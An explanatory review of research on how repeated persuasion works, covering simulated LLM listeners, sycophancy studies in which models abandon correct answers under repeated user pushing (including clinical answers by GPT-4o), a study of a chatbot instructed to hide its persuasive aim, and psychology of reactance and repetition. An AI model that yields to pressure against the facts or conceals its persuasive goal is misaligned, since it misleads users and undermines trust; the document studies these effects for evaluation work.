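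Changing the model that played the listener had a smaller effect in the two tests where this was checked. When a Claude model replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the new rankings of persuaders correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. The listener's character could matter more. Reduce Meat uses one easily persuaded character and one stubborn one, and the rankings from the two correlated at −0.30. A tester who used only the easily persuaded character might choose the wrong persuader for the stubborn one.

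### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

Stable rankings don't show that real people would respond as simulated listeners do. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups in two ways. The first used debates from Change My View, an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. A judge model's scores separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion with an AUC of 96, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50. The researchers then deleted each person's last reply and had a simulated listener write a new one. The AUC fell to 66.9, or 60.5 if the simulation had no profile of the person. The judge was good at recognising persuasion from people's real replies, but the simulated listeners were much worse at reproducing who would be persuaded.

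In the second comparison, five people and simulations based on their profiles debated the same persuader. The average effect was similar, at 4.94 on a 9-point scale with the people and 4.77 with the simulations, but the correlation between the paired conversations was only 0.45. Simulations can therefore match the average and still mispredict which conversations go badly, and a search for backlash depends on identifying those conversations.

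Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to build a better simulated listener. They first had GPT-5 argue with people who reported their belief after every message, so that they could compare the simulation with human conversations. The simulated listener contains a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span may support the belief that social media make people stupid.

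The network changes in three steps after each message. A language model first splits the message into separate claims and estimates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probabilities of the relevant beliefs, giving more weight to the style of argument this listener finds convincing. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. Moore and colleagues compared this listener with a plain language model and with one that had a description of the linked beliefs in its instructions but no rule for updating them.

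A judge model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations of each kind and scored how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian listener scored 81.3 and the real people 80.0. The plain model scored 64.7, and the model with the extra description 64.2.

These scores measure how plausible GPT-5.4 rates a transcript. A score of 81 doesn't mean the simulation behaves more like a human than real people do, and a convincing transcript may still end at the wrong belief. The Bayesian listener's replies also came from GPT-5.4 mini, a model closely related to the judge, which may have raised its score relative to the human transcripts.

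Moore and colleagues also ran a pilot comparison without the judge. They started the simulations from real people's beliefs on one issue and measured how far the simulations' final beliefs and belief changes were from those of other people who had started from similar positions. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian listener and 14.5 for both language models, so the large gap in human-likeness seen with the judge almost disappeared. Using one real person to predict another gave an error of 15.1 points. The simulations' small advantage over a real person doesn't show that they are realistic, because a prediction close to the average will usually beat one based on a single, unusual person.

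Their most useful check for a study of repeated pressure used a deliberately bad persuader that stated in every turn only that the proposition was true, or that it was false. On average, this persuader moved the plain listener's beliefs 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did, and moved the listener with the extra description 9.8 points more. It moved the Bayesian listener's beliefs 6.9 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain listener went from 3 to 92 out of 100 when the bad persuader just repeated its claim, but stayed at 3 when GPT-5 argued the same side.

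Moore and colleagues counted movement in either direction here, so these figures don't show whether the listener was persuaded or repelled. In a separate comparison of six persuaders that did account for direction, the bad persuader came second with the plain listener, first with the listener that had the extra description, and last with the Bayesian one. Its rivals included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which were among the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials against human experts. The first two listeners were persuaded more by a repeated sentence than by most of these models, so they are poor guides to how repetition affects people.

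The Bayesian listener avoided this error, but it doesn't model backlash. It treats claims as evidence, and Moore and colleagues say it leaves out many social and emotional influences, including trust and threats to identity. A person may reject a sound argument because they are tired of hearing it, but the listener's rule for updating beliefs doesn't account for this.

### Language models under repeated pressure

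Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, use the model as the listener and show more directly what happens when someone keeps pushing it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The first turn contained only the question. In each of the next three turns, a scripted user pushed for a particular answer, which was wrong whenever the question had a correct answer.

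In 13.2% of conversations where the model had not already endorsed the user's answer, it did so by the end. Of these adoptions, 84.0% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. These are about 11.1%, 1.2% and 0.9% of all such conversations, so the later pushes added far less than the first. A test that first measures after the opening push, as Reduce Meat does, could miss most of such an effect.

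The figures count only adoptions that lasted to the final turn. The rate was 16.5% including models that gave in and later changed back, so about one in five concessions was reversed by the end. For example, in conversations about personal choices where the user went from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 85% after the first push to 30% after the second. When the user was in despair throughout, the rate after the second push was 72%. The change of mood therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra push, but a tester who looked only at the number of pushes would have attributed the drop to repetition.

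Adding pressure to the wording did not increase adoption. The adoption rate was 15.0% with plain repetition, 12.9% when the user added a fallacy, such as a false appeal to authority, and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal. The results don't show that the models resisted because of the pressure itself, although the pattern looks a little like reactance.

Yielding depended far more on whether the model could check the answer. On the hardest logic puzzles, models yielded in 35.5% of cases when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two models at maximum reasoning effort, neither adopted any wrong answers on the reasoning questions. Turning on a simulated listener's reasoning could therefore make the same persuader look much weaker.

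In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took clinical cases that GPT-4o had answered correctly and sent it the same challenge ten times, with no new information.

| Repeated challenge | Cases where the answer changed | Average round of first change | Correct after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | 22.7% | 4.6 | 86.6% |
| From a physician | 9.7% | 6.0 | 93.1% |
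| From a senior physician | 8.3% | 4.5 | 94.0% |
| Other physicians agree | 15.7% | 5.2 | 86.1% |
| Names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 4.6 | 84.1% |

The first change came around rounds 4 to 6 on average, much later than in the study by Yang and colleagues. This doesn't establish a breaking point at the fifth push, because first changes spread evenly over ten rounds would average 5.5. Every challenge in the table expressed disagreement, and there was no group in which GPT-4o answered the same case ten times without being challenged, so it's unclear how many changes were ordinary variation.

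The two studies also differ in design. Yang and colleagues stopped after three pushes, so they could not observe later concessions, and their user always named the desired answer. Zhu and colleagues tested ten rounds on one older model, and four of their five challenges were only statements that the model was wrong.

Changes were more likely to last when the challenge named a wrong answer. With plain disagreement, the answer changed at some point in 22.7% of cases but was wrong at the end in only 13.4%, so roughly four in ten of the changed cases had returned to the correct answer. When the challenge named a wrong answer, 16.0% changed and 15.9% were wrong at the end. A tester who measured only the final answer would have missed many of the changes under plain disagreement, but almost none when the challenge named an answer.

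Neither study can show a boomerang effect, because both count only departures from an initial answer. A model that was correct at the start and became more certain would be recorded as not having moved.

### A listener with backlash built in

Designers can instead instruct a simulated listener to resent pressure. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in PersuArena, a set of 120 simulated conversations about health, money, work, education and relationships. Each listener has a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being told what to do. Its instructions are meant to make it more resistant when the persuader gives commands or repeats arguments, and permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader uses more than twice without progress.

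Liu and colleagues took the general ideas from psychological research, but they describe the specific rules, including the limit on repetition, as their own design choices. If persuasion in PersuArena collapsed after the second repetition, that would confirm that the simulated listener had followed its instructions, but it would be no evidence that people have the same limit.

The designers also decided how a failed attempt ends. They instructed the listener to end the conversation without a decision if the persuader has offered nothing new for two or more turns. A real listener might do that, but might also give in to end the argument or become more opposed. Liu and colleagues tracked the listener's state with three yes-or-no questions about whether it felt understood, found the persuader effective and was becoming more open. They did not ask whether it felt pressured, but they suggest doing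 so in future work.

Even with these instructions, the results depended heavily on which model played the listener. A persuader that Liu and colleagues trained in PersuArena won full acceptance in 75% of its conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% with Qwen3 14B and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. They did not test the trained persuader on people, and they do not claim that the simulation is as realistic as a human listener.

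A simulated listener can still be useful for checking a test. If a tester programs the listener to turn against the persuader after six pushes, the analysis should find a turning point at six. If it finds one at ten, or none at all, the tester can correct the analysis before paying for a human trial.

### What to simulate and what to test with people

Simulation is most reliable for studying the persuader's own behaviour. Testers can check whether a model refuses, whether it delivers all fourteen pushes or stops at eight, and whether it starts inventing facts when it runs out of arguments. A judge model can count much of this, though people should check a sample of its labels. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the shared verdict of two judge models on 118 of 120 replies. The judges had to decide whether a reply endorsed a particular answer,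 which is easier than deciding whether it would change someone's mind.

Simulated listeners can also help testers choose which prompts and arguments to try on people. For this, testers should use several listener models and a range of characters, and keep only the differences between prompts or arguments that appear with most of them. They should also include a persuader that merely restates its position. If it does as well as a persuader with real arguments, the listener isn't suitable for testing repetition. A judge's overall score can't replace this check, because Han and colleagues found that repeated arguments in longer conversations did not always lower the score for persuasive effect.

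Testers need human listeners to measure the size of an effect in points, find the turning point and detect any boomerang. A simulated listener may show no backlash because the underlying model is compliant, or show backlash because its designers instructed it to. Before using simulated listeners for this, a tester would have to compare them with people at several doses, including some high enough to annoy, and show that both response curves bend at the same dose. A match after two pushes would not be enough, because a listener that yields to any repetition and one that eventually loses patience can look the same that early.

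## Reactance: what it is and how to measure it

The simulated listeners in PersuArena acted resentful when given commands because Liu and colleagues had instructed them to. The usual explanation for why people resent commands is reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory in 1966, and health researchers have since used it to explain why some campaigns lead people to do the opposite of what the campaigns advise.

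A persuader can also do worse as it presses harder because its arguments are weak, or because listeners get bored or see through the attempt. A tester who can't tell these causes from reactance can't predict whether a more tactful or better-informed persuader would do better.

### Brehm's theory step by step

Reactance theory starts with a person's freedom to act, feel or hold an opinion. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that people have such a freedom only if they know about it and believe they can use it. A congestion charge, for example, would restrict a freedom that regular drivers into the city centre have and people without cars do not. Both groups may still value the freedom to make up their own minds about the charge.

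Then something threatens the freedom by making it harder to use. In persuasion, the threat usually comes from the message. Any attempt to persuade threatens the listener's freedom to some extent, but some messages threaten it more than others. A persuader that cites traffic figures leaves the motorist to judge them, while one that tells him he has to support the charge tries to take the decision away from him.

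A threat to a person's freedom produces reactance, which is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. Some people are more prone to reactance than others. Researchers measure this tendency with questionnaires such as the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, and people with high scores tend to feel more threatened by persuasive messages.

Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. They can do this directly, by refusing what the persuader urges or doing what it discourages, which can produce a boomerang effect. The motorist might also do it indirectly, by becoming fonder of driving, dismissing the persuader as biased, denying that the city has a congestion problem, or asserting himself over something else.

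A motorist may dismiss the persuader without changing his view of the charge, so a test that finds no boomerang hasn't ruled out reactance. A boomerang doesn't prove reactance either, although researchers long argued that it did. Jack and Sharon Brehm wrote in 1981 that nobody could measure reactance directly, and experimenters instead inferred it from the resistance it was supposed to explain.

A message that strongly threatens people's freedom can push them away from the position it advocates, which is called a boomerang effect. In a doctoral dissertation, Bessarabova (2010) compared messages that posed a low or high threat to freedom, using separate control groups, and reported a boomerang effect on both attitudes and intentions when the threat was high.

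### One state behind anger and negative thoughts

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure reactance. In two experiments, one about flossing and one about student drinking, they varied how much a message threatened people's freedom and compared four accounts of how the threat changes attitudes. The first treats reactance as counterarguing alone, in which the listener mentally disputes the message, and the second treats it as anger alone. The third includes both, with each affecting the attitude separately. The fourth treats reactance as a single state that appears as anger and negative thoughts together. The fourth account fitted the data best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally.

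Researchers call this the intertwined model. If *R* is the listener's reactance, which nobody can observe, then

anger = *a* × *R* + other influences

negative thoughts = *b* × *R* + other influences

The listener's attitude depends on *R*, so anger and negative thoughts have no separate effects on that attitude. Anything that raises *R* should raise anger and negative thoughts in the ratio *a* to *b*. If researchers express all the links as correlations, the correlations of anger and negative thoughts with resistance should also be in that ratio.

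Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants, and the model that treats reactance as a single state again fit the data best. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, reports the size of each link.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Threatening language and anger | 0.21 |
| Threatening language and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
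| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

The link from language to anger is 1.24 times as strong as the link from language to negative thoughts (0.21/0.17), and anger predicts resistance 1.28 times as strongly as negative thoughts do (0.23/0.18). These ratios are close, as they should be under the single-state model. This is only modest support for the model, because the four estimates come from partly different sets of studies, and separate effects of anger and negative thoughts could produce similar ratios by chance.

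All four links are fairly weak. If threatening language affected persuasion only through anger, its correlation with persuasion would be 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. Forceful messages would then be less persuasive than mild ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 2.6 points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale with a standard deviation of 27 points.

The real gap would be larger if anger captures only part of reactance, and smaller if some of the link between anger and resistance isn't causal. Experimenters assigned the language but not the anger, so some of the link may come from people who got angrier and stayed opposed because they were against the proposal from the start.

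Adding forceful phrases to a message doesn't necessarily produce more reactance. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled research on health messages with 10,658 participants. According to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, the paper found that forceful messages made people feel threatened, but that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. A tester who raises the pressure by adding one more "must" at each step therefore has to check that listeners felt more threatened.

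### What to ask listeners

*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used widely adopted items for threat, anger and negative thoughts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used items that suit a conversation, covering counterarguing and recognising persuasion. Listeners rate how much they agree with each statement.

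| Measure | Sample item | What the other items ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | "The message threatened my freedom to choose" | Deciding for the listener, manipulation, pressure |
| Anger | "This message makes me feel irritated" | Feeling annoyed, aggravated or angry |
| Negative thoughts | "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable" | Whether the thoughts were mostly negative or bad |
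| Counterarguing | "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head" | Looking for flaws, thinking of contrary information |
| Recognising persuasion | "While chatting, I was aware that my conversation partner was trying to persuade me" | Attempts to influence, the strategies used |

Anger and negative thoughts aren't enough to show reactance, because a message can annoy people for unrelated reasons, such as bad grammar. In Brehm's theory, reactance is a response to a perceived threat to one's freedom, so a tester who finds anger without any sense of threat has probably found something else.

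Dillard and Shen measured negative thoughts by asking people to write down what had gone through their minds. Research assistants split each answer into separate thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant, and counted the thoughts that were negative about the message. The method is slow, and some thoughts are hard to classify. For example, "Is this claim true?" could be an objection or curiosity. Some researchers therefore ask participants to classify their own thoughts, and others use rating items like those in the table.

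The trial protocol *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* uses ratings because of its large sample, and cites a comparison of three methods that found ratings economical and easy to use outside a laboratory. But as of 2019, Reynolds-Tylus knew of no focused research on whether ratings were as valid as lists of thoughts.

Testers can also check counterarguing scores against the transcripts, because listeners often object in writing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the transcripts for phrases such as "not convinced" and found at least one in 10% of conversations. The listeners who used these phrases averaged 4.58 out of 7 on counterarguing, compared with 3.61 for the rest, and were only slightly angrier. The counterarguing scale therefore reflects something people also do in conversation, though most people who disagree don't use such phrases.

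The Salzburg State Reactance Scale is a ten-item alternative that covers the feeling of reactance, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes. The version in *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* includes a statement about wanting to do the opposite of what an advertisement suggested. An item like this is a poor choice for explaining a boomerang effect because it partly measures the effect itself.

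### Other reasons for resisting

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people learn how persuasion works and use that knowledge to cope with it. A listener who realises that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may check its claims more carefully or discount them, without feeling that anyone has limited their choices. A bored listener stops paying attention. A listener who considers the arguments and rejects them as weak is being reasonable.

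The reactance scales don't separate these causes cleanly. Two of the four threat items are statements that the message tried to manipulate or pressure the listener, and someone who calmly recognised a persuasion attempt could agree with both. Kim, Levine and Allen found that poor arguments and personal insults also produce anger and negative thoughts together. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports consistent results from a replication on a topic where a boomerang was observable. A high combined score therefore shows that a message provoked people, but not that it did so by threatening their freedom.

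A tester can learn more by changing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same.

| Possible cause | What listeners should report | Change that should reduce the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | A threat to freedom, with anger and negative thoughts | Remind them that the choice is theirs |
| Recognising persuasion | Awareness of the aim and counterarguing, with little anger | Make the aim less obvious |
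| Boredom | Low attention and interest, with little threat or anger | Vary the wording and examples |
| Weak arguments | Low ratings of the arguments, even in a mild tone | Use stronger arguments in the same tone |

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening, and complied more often, if it ended by telling them they were free to refuse. If the same reminder restored the effect a persuader had lost by the tenth push, reactance would be the most likely explanation. That explanation would be less convincing if the reminder also made the persuader seem more polite or broke up a monotonous conversation.

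It is hard to make the persuader's aim less obvious after several explicit pushes, and hiding it from volunteers raises ethical problems. A tester can instead tell a randomly chosen half of the listeners the aim at the start. If later pushes do harm mainly by revealing the aim, they should do less harm to listeners who already know it. If they do just as much harm in both groups, recognizing the aim is probably not the main cause.

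### A direct chatbot and a polite one

Cox and colleagues asked 158 American adults to imagine making a decision that went against good advice. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure plans to eat a large fast-food meal. Each participant told a chatbot about two such plans, one affecting themselves and one affecting society, and GPT-4o replied to each with a one- or two-sentence correction.

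The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot told the person what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one suggested an alternative. The third made a criticism as if by accident, then corrected itself. Participants rated the replies from 1 to 7 and described in writing how each had affected their plans. One of the researchers classified these answers without knowing which style had prompted them.

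| Style | Threat to freedom | Anger | Rated persuasiveness | Answers expressing an intention to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Slip and correction | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 22% |

Direct replies seemed more threatening and less persuasive than polite ones, as reactance theory predicts. The published standard errors were calculated as if the 316 responses were independent, but each participant gave two, so the results look more certain than they are. A rough recalculation that counts each person only once still puts the difference in threat about four standard errors from zero.

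Threat can't explain all the differences. Replies with a slip seemed about as threatening as direct ones, but participants rated them as more persuasive. Some participants found these replies funny or human, which may have offset some of the irritation.

A message can bore people without provoking reactance. Several participants called the polite replies bland or generic, yet these replies scored lowest on threat and anger and highest on persuasiveness. But participants received only one short correction in each conversation, so the experiment can't show how boredom would affect people by the tenth correction.

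The polite and direct chatbots also differed in content. In the published examples, the direct chatbot gives an instruction without a reason. Two of the polite replies give a reason, for example that public transport would reduce the person's carbon footprint. Some of the polite chatbot's advantage may therefore come from better arguments. A cleaner test would give the same reasons in both versions.

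Participants rated how persuasive a reply was, but nobody recorded their views before and after it, so these figures don't measure a change in attitude. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that perceived effectiveness influences actual effectiveness, so the ratings still have some value. But criticising a message is also an indirect way to restore a freedom, so an irritated person may call a reply unpersuasive even though it has shifted their view. The 0.82 gap in ratings can't be converted into points of agreement.

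The written answers include apparent boomerang effects. One participant said the direct chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm". The experiment can't show whether direct feedback left people more attached to their plans than no feedback would have, because the scenario had already told participants what they intended to do and every group received a correction.

### A chatbot that reveals its aim

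Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did measure attitudes. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk for two to six turns with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. They told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* trials, and chose policies on which those trials had found relatively large effects. They told all participants that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

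The groups differed only in what listeners saw around the chat. One group saw no notice. Another saw a label saying that their conversation partner was an AI. A third saw the label, a warning that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal that goal. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about which group a listener was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

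Agreement with the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the warning. After adjustment for starting attitudes, the warning reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The label made almost no difference, probably because at least 98% of listeners in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Only 79% of those who saw the warning correctly recalled it. In an exploratory analysis, the warning reduced persuasion by an estimated 8.6 points among listeners who recalled it because they had seen it.

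Listeners who saw the warning still moved towards the policy on average, just less far, so this drop is not a boomerang. Because all three groups met the persuader, the experiment can't show how agreement would have changed without one. This makes the drop in points more reliable than the claim that the warning halved persuasion. If agreement would have risen by 2 points anyway, for example, the persuasive effect fell from 11.1 to 4.3 points, a reduction of 61%.

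Recognition explains the drop better than reactance does. Compared with the label alone, the warning raised awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 and counterarguing by 0.49 on 7-point scales, but anger by only 0.13 (interval −0.02 to 0.27). The intertwined model predicts that anger and negative thoughts rise together, and in the pooled studies of threatening language, anger rose slightly more. Here, counterarguing rose nearly three times as much as anger (0.31 versus 0.11 standard deviations).

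That doesn't rule out reactance. Anger was 0.15 higher than in the group that saw no notice. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the test was not planned. The researchers asked about manipulation but did not use the full scale for threat to freedom. They also measured anger and counterarguing after the final attitude questions, so they can't establish that either caused the drop. Listeners who saw the warning found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. They may have been restoring their freedom indirectly, or they may simply have disapproved of a chatbot instructed to hide its purpose.

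Listeners who began 50 points lower on the agreement scale scored 0.42 higher on anger and 1.06 higher on counterarguing. This supports the suspicion that some of the correlation between anger and resistance in the meta-analysis reflects opposition people already held. Testers should adjust for starting attitudes before concluding that anger made people resist.

Average anger was below 2 out of 7 in all three groups, and 2.45 with the direct chatbot. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (Sumi and Osawa, 2026) also found little reactance when virtual dogs, cats and horses encouraged people to do everyday tasks. But none of these experiments varied how long the persuader kept pressing, so they offer little evidence about heavy pressure.

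The warning experiment suggests how repeated pressure could reduce persuasion without making anyone angry. A persuader that keeps asking for agreement reveals its aim as clearly as a warning would, and listeners may respond by examining its claims more closely without ending the conversation. Listeners who saw the warning wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, so a longer conversation can be a sign of resistance.

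## What experiments on repeated messages found

Psychologists and advertising researchers have studied repetition for more than fifty years, usually by showing people the same message repeatedly and asking what they think of it. These experiments provide the best-known evidence that repeating a message can make it more persuasive at first and then less persuasive. They are an imperfect guide to conversation, because a recorded speech or an advertisement can't reply to objections.

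### One message heard up to five times

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty ran two of the most cited experiments. In the first (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979), people heard a message once, three times or five times in succession, while a control group heard nothing. Everyone rated their agreement with the message's position, and the listeners wrote down the arguments they could remember. The second experiment had no control group, but its listeners also listed their thoughts.

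A university summary, *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, describes the second experiment in more detail. In language-laboratory booths, 193 students listened to a well-argued case for giving their university more money. Some heard a version in which tuition fees would not rise, and others heard one in which students would pay $70 more per quarter. The experiment combined these two versions with three different numbers of hearings, making six groups of about 32 students. After the last hearing, the students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and had three minutes to list what they had been thinking. Two judges classified these thoughts as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and agreed on more than 95% of them.

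Students agreed with the proposal more after hearing the message three times than after hearing it once, but their agreement fell again by the fifth hearing. This happened whether or not the proposal would cost them money, although they agreed more with the free version. Counterarguments showed the opposite pattern, falling at first and then rising. Thoughts unrelated to the topic became more common throughout.

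The number of arguments students remembered had almost no correlation with how far their attitudes changed. Repetition therefore doesn't seem to persuade people simply by teaching them the arguments, and a tester can't use a memory test instead of measuring attitudes.

The experiment tested only three numbers of hearings, so it locates the turning point only roughly. Agreement could have peaked at two, three or four hearings. The fall in agreement by the fifth hearing is wear-out. The second experiment, which provides the evidence about counterarguments, can't show a boomerang because it had no group that didn't hear the message.

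Cacioppo and Petty suggested that by the fifth hearing, tedium or reactance led students to attack a message that now annoyed them. Their measures can't separate these two causes. The students also listened through headphones in booths, whereas people who can switch off a message may never hear it a fifth time.

### How two processes produce a peak

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who proposed around 1970 that repetition has two opposing effects on how much people like something. It becomes more pleasant as it grows familiar and easier to take in, but it also becomes tedious. In persuasion, early hearings help listeners follow the argument and see what it implies, while later ones mostly bore or irritate them.

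Neither process has to change direction for the total effect to rise and then fall. Suppose that understanding can add at most 12 points of agreement, and that each hearing supplies half of whatever is still missing. Suppose also that every hearing costs 1 point in tedium. After *n* hearings, the persuasive effect is

12 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) − *n*

These figures are invented, but they show how the curve gets its shape.

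| Hearings | Gain from understanding | Loss from tedium | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 12 | 0.0 |

The third hearing adds 1.5 points of understanding and 1 point of tedium, so the net effect still rises. The fourth adds only 0.75 points of understanding and another point of tedium, so the effect begins to fall. The turning point is therefore at three hearings, and the break-even dose, where the net effect returns to zero, is at about twelve.

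If tedium subtracts 2 points per hearing instead of 1, the turning point moves to two hearings and the break-even dose to about six. If it subtracts half a point, they move to four and about 24. In this example, a fourfold difference in tedium shifts the turning point by only two hearings but the break-even dose by about 18. Two studies could therefore find that persuasion peaks after a similar number of hearings but reverses after different numbers.

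Two opposing processes produce a peak only if the gain levels off while the loss from tedium continues to grow. If that loss also levels off, the effect may stop changing. A peak wouldn't prove Berlyne's account either, because a listener who began to suspect the persuader's motives after the third hearing would produce the same curve.

The thoughts that Cacioppo and Petty collected only partly fit the account. Unrelated thoughts rose steadily with repetition, as they should if people were getting bored, but only thoughts about the topic were related to agreement. Tedium may therefore reduce agreement by giving people a reason to start arguing back.

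### Changing the message between repetitions

If tedium causes wear-out, varying the message should delay it. In an early test in 1969, Grass and Wallace had viewers press a foot pedal continuously to keep a television picture clear, and measured their interest by how fast they pressed. Interest fell rapidly after six showings of the same commercial, but did not fall significantly when viewers saw six different commercials for the same product. The researchers did not ask what viewers thought of the product.

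In *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990) showed students slides with a soundtrack, presented as a pilot for a television programme, that included advertisements for an invented pen called the Omega 3. Half the students expected to choose a free pen afterwards and believed the Omega 3 would soon be on sale in their city. The other half expected a different gift and believed the pen would be sold far away, so they had little reason to think about the pen.

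In the first study, with 294 students, the advertisements all contained the same six arguments. Some students saw the same advertisement four or eight times. Others saw versions with a different endorser, layout, typeface and wording each time. The second study, with 200 students, kept the appearance constant and varied the arguments. Each advertisement contained two arguments, and students saw three or five advertisements. In both studies, comparison groups saw one advertisement.

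| What changed | Students' interest in pens | Moderate repetition (4 or 3) | High repetition (8 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Low | Varied version liked more | No clear difference |
| Appearance | High | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Arguments | Low | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Arguments | High | Varied version liked more | No clear difference |

Students with little interest in pens liked the Omega 3 pen less after seeing four identical advertisements than other students did after seeing one. When the four advertisements had different pictures and wording, students liked the pen about as much as after one advertisement, so the variation prevented a loss but did not make the campaign more persuasive.

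Changing the arguments worked better on the interested students. After three advertisements with different arguments, they liked the pen significantly more than students who had seen only one advertisement. But they had also seen six arguments for buying it instead of two, so some of the gain may come from the extra arguments rather than relief from boredom. By the fifth advertisement, students in the varied group had seen ten arguments, all of which had done well in earlier testing. But they no longer liked the pen clearly more than students who had seen the same two arguments five times.

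The second study is too small to be conclusive. It had 20 students per group, and its comparison between varied and identical arguments at three exposures fell short of the usual standard of significance (*p* < 0.09). If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points on the nine-point scale, the difference between two groups of 20 would have a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so the study could easily miss an effect large enough to matter to an advertiser. Neither study can show a boomerang, because neither had a group that saw no advertisements.

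Repeating one argument in new words resembles what the first study tested, and making a new argument each time resembles what the second tested. These results suggest that rewording helps mainly with listeners who aren't paying much attention, while new arguments help mainly with listeners who are.

### How much listeners care and what they already think

Repetition can also change how carefully people think about a message. Researchers measure this by giving some listeners strong arguments for a proposal and others weak ones. Listeners who weigh the arguments should find the strong ones much more persuasive, while those who don't should respond to both about equally.

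Earlier experiments with this method contradicted each other. In 1989, Cacioppo and Petty found that students distinguished strong from weak arguments better after hearing them three times than after hearing them once. In 2001, Garcia-Marques and Mackie found that students distinguished them after hearing them once, but not after hearing them two or more times. In *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing* (2004), Claypool, Mackie and colleagues suspected that the topics explained the difference. Students in the first study heard about compulsory final exams at their own university, while those in the second heard about industrial regulations to control acid rain.

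Claypool and colleagues tested this by giving every student a message on the examination topic and varying how relevant it seemed. They told the high-relevance groups that the message came from a faculty committee and concerned a change the university was considering. They told the low-relevance groups that local school pupils had made it for an experiment. Students heard the message once or three times.

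When the message seemed unimportant, students who heard it once were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, but those who heard it three times showed no clear difference. When it seemed important, the pattern reversed, and only students who heard it three times responded differently to strong and weak arguments. Students who heard it three times did not report being more tired, so fatigue probably wasn't the cause.

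In a second experiment, some students first heard the examination message as background noise while reading about something else. They then read the message, believing that the examinations would begin either the next year or in ten years. In the ten-year group, the earlier exposure made weak arguments about 1 point more persuasive on a nine-point scale. Adjusting for how familiar the arguments seemed reduced this effect to 0.14 points, which suggests that students mistook familiarity for a reason to agree. The estimate comes from only 18 people. In the next-year group, the earlier exposure made no clear difference.

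The experiments split 85 and 63 students into eight groups each, or about eleven and eight per group, so the exact pattern needs confirmation in larger samples. They also compared only two levels of exposure, so they can't locate a turning point. But they provide a plausible explanation for why repetition can help a poor argument with one audience and expose its flaws to another. The simulated listeners that Moore and colleagues persuaded by repeating an unsupported claim behaved like an extreme version of the indifferent students.

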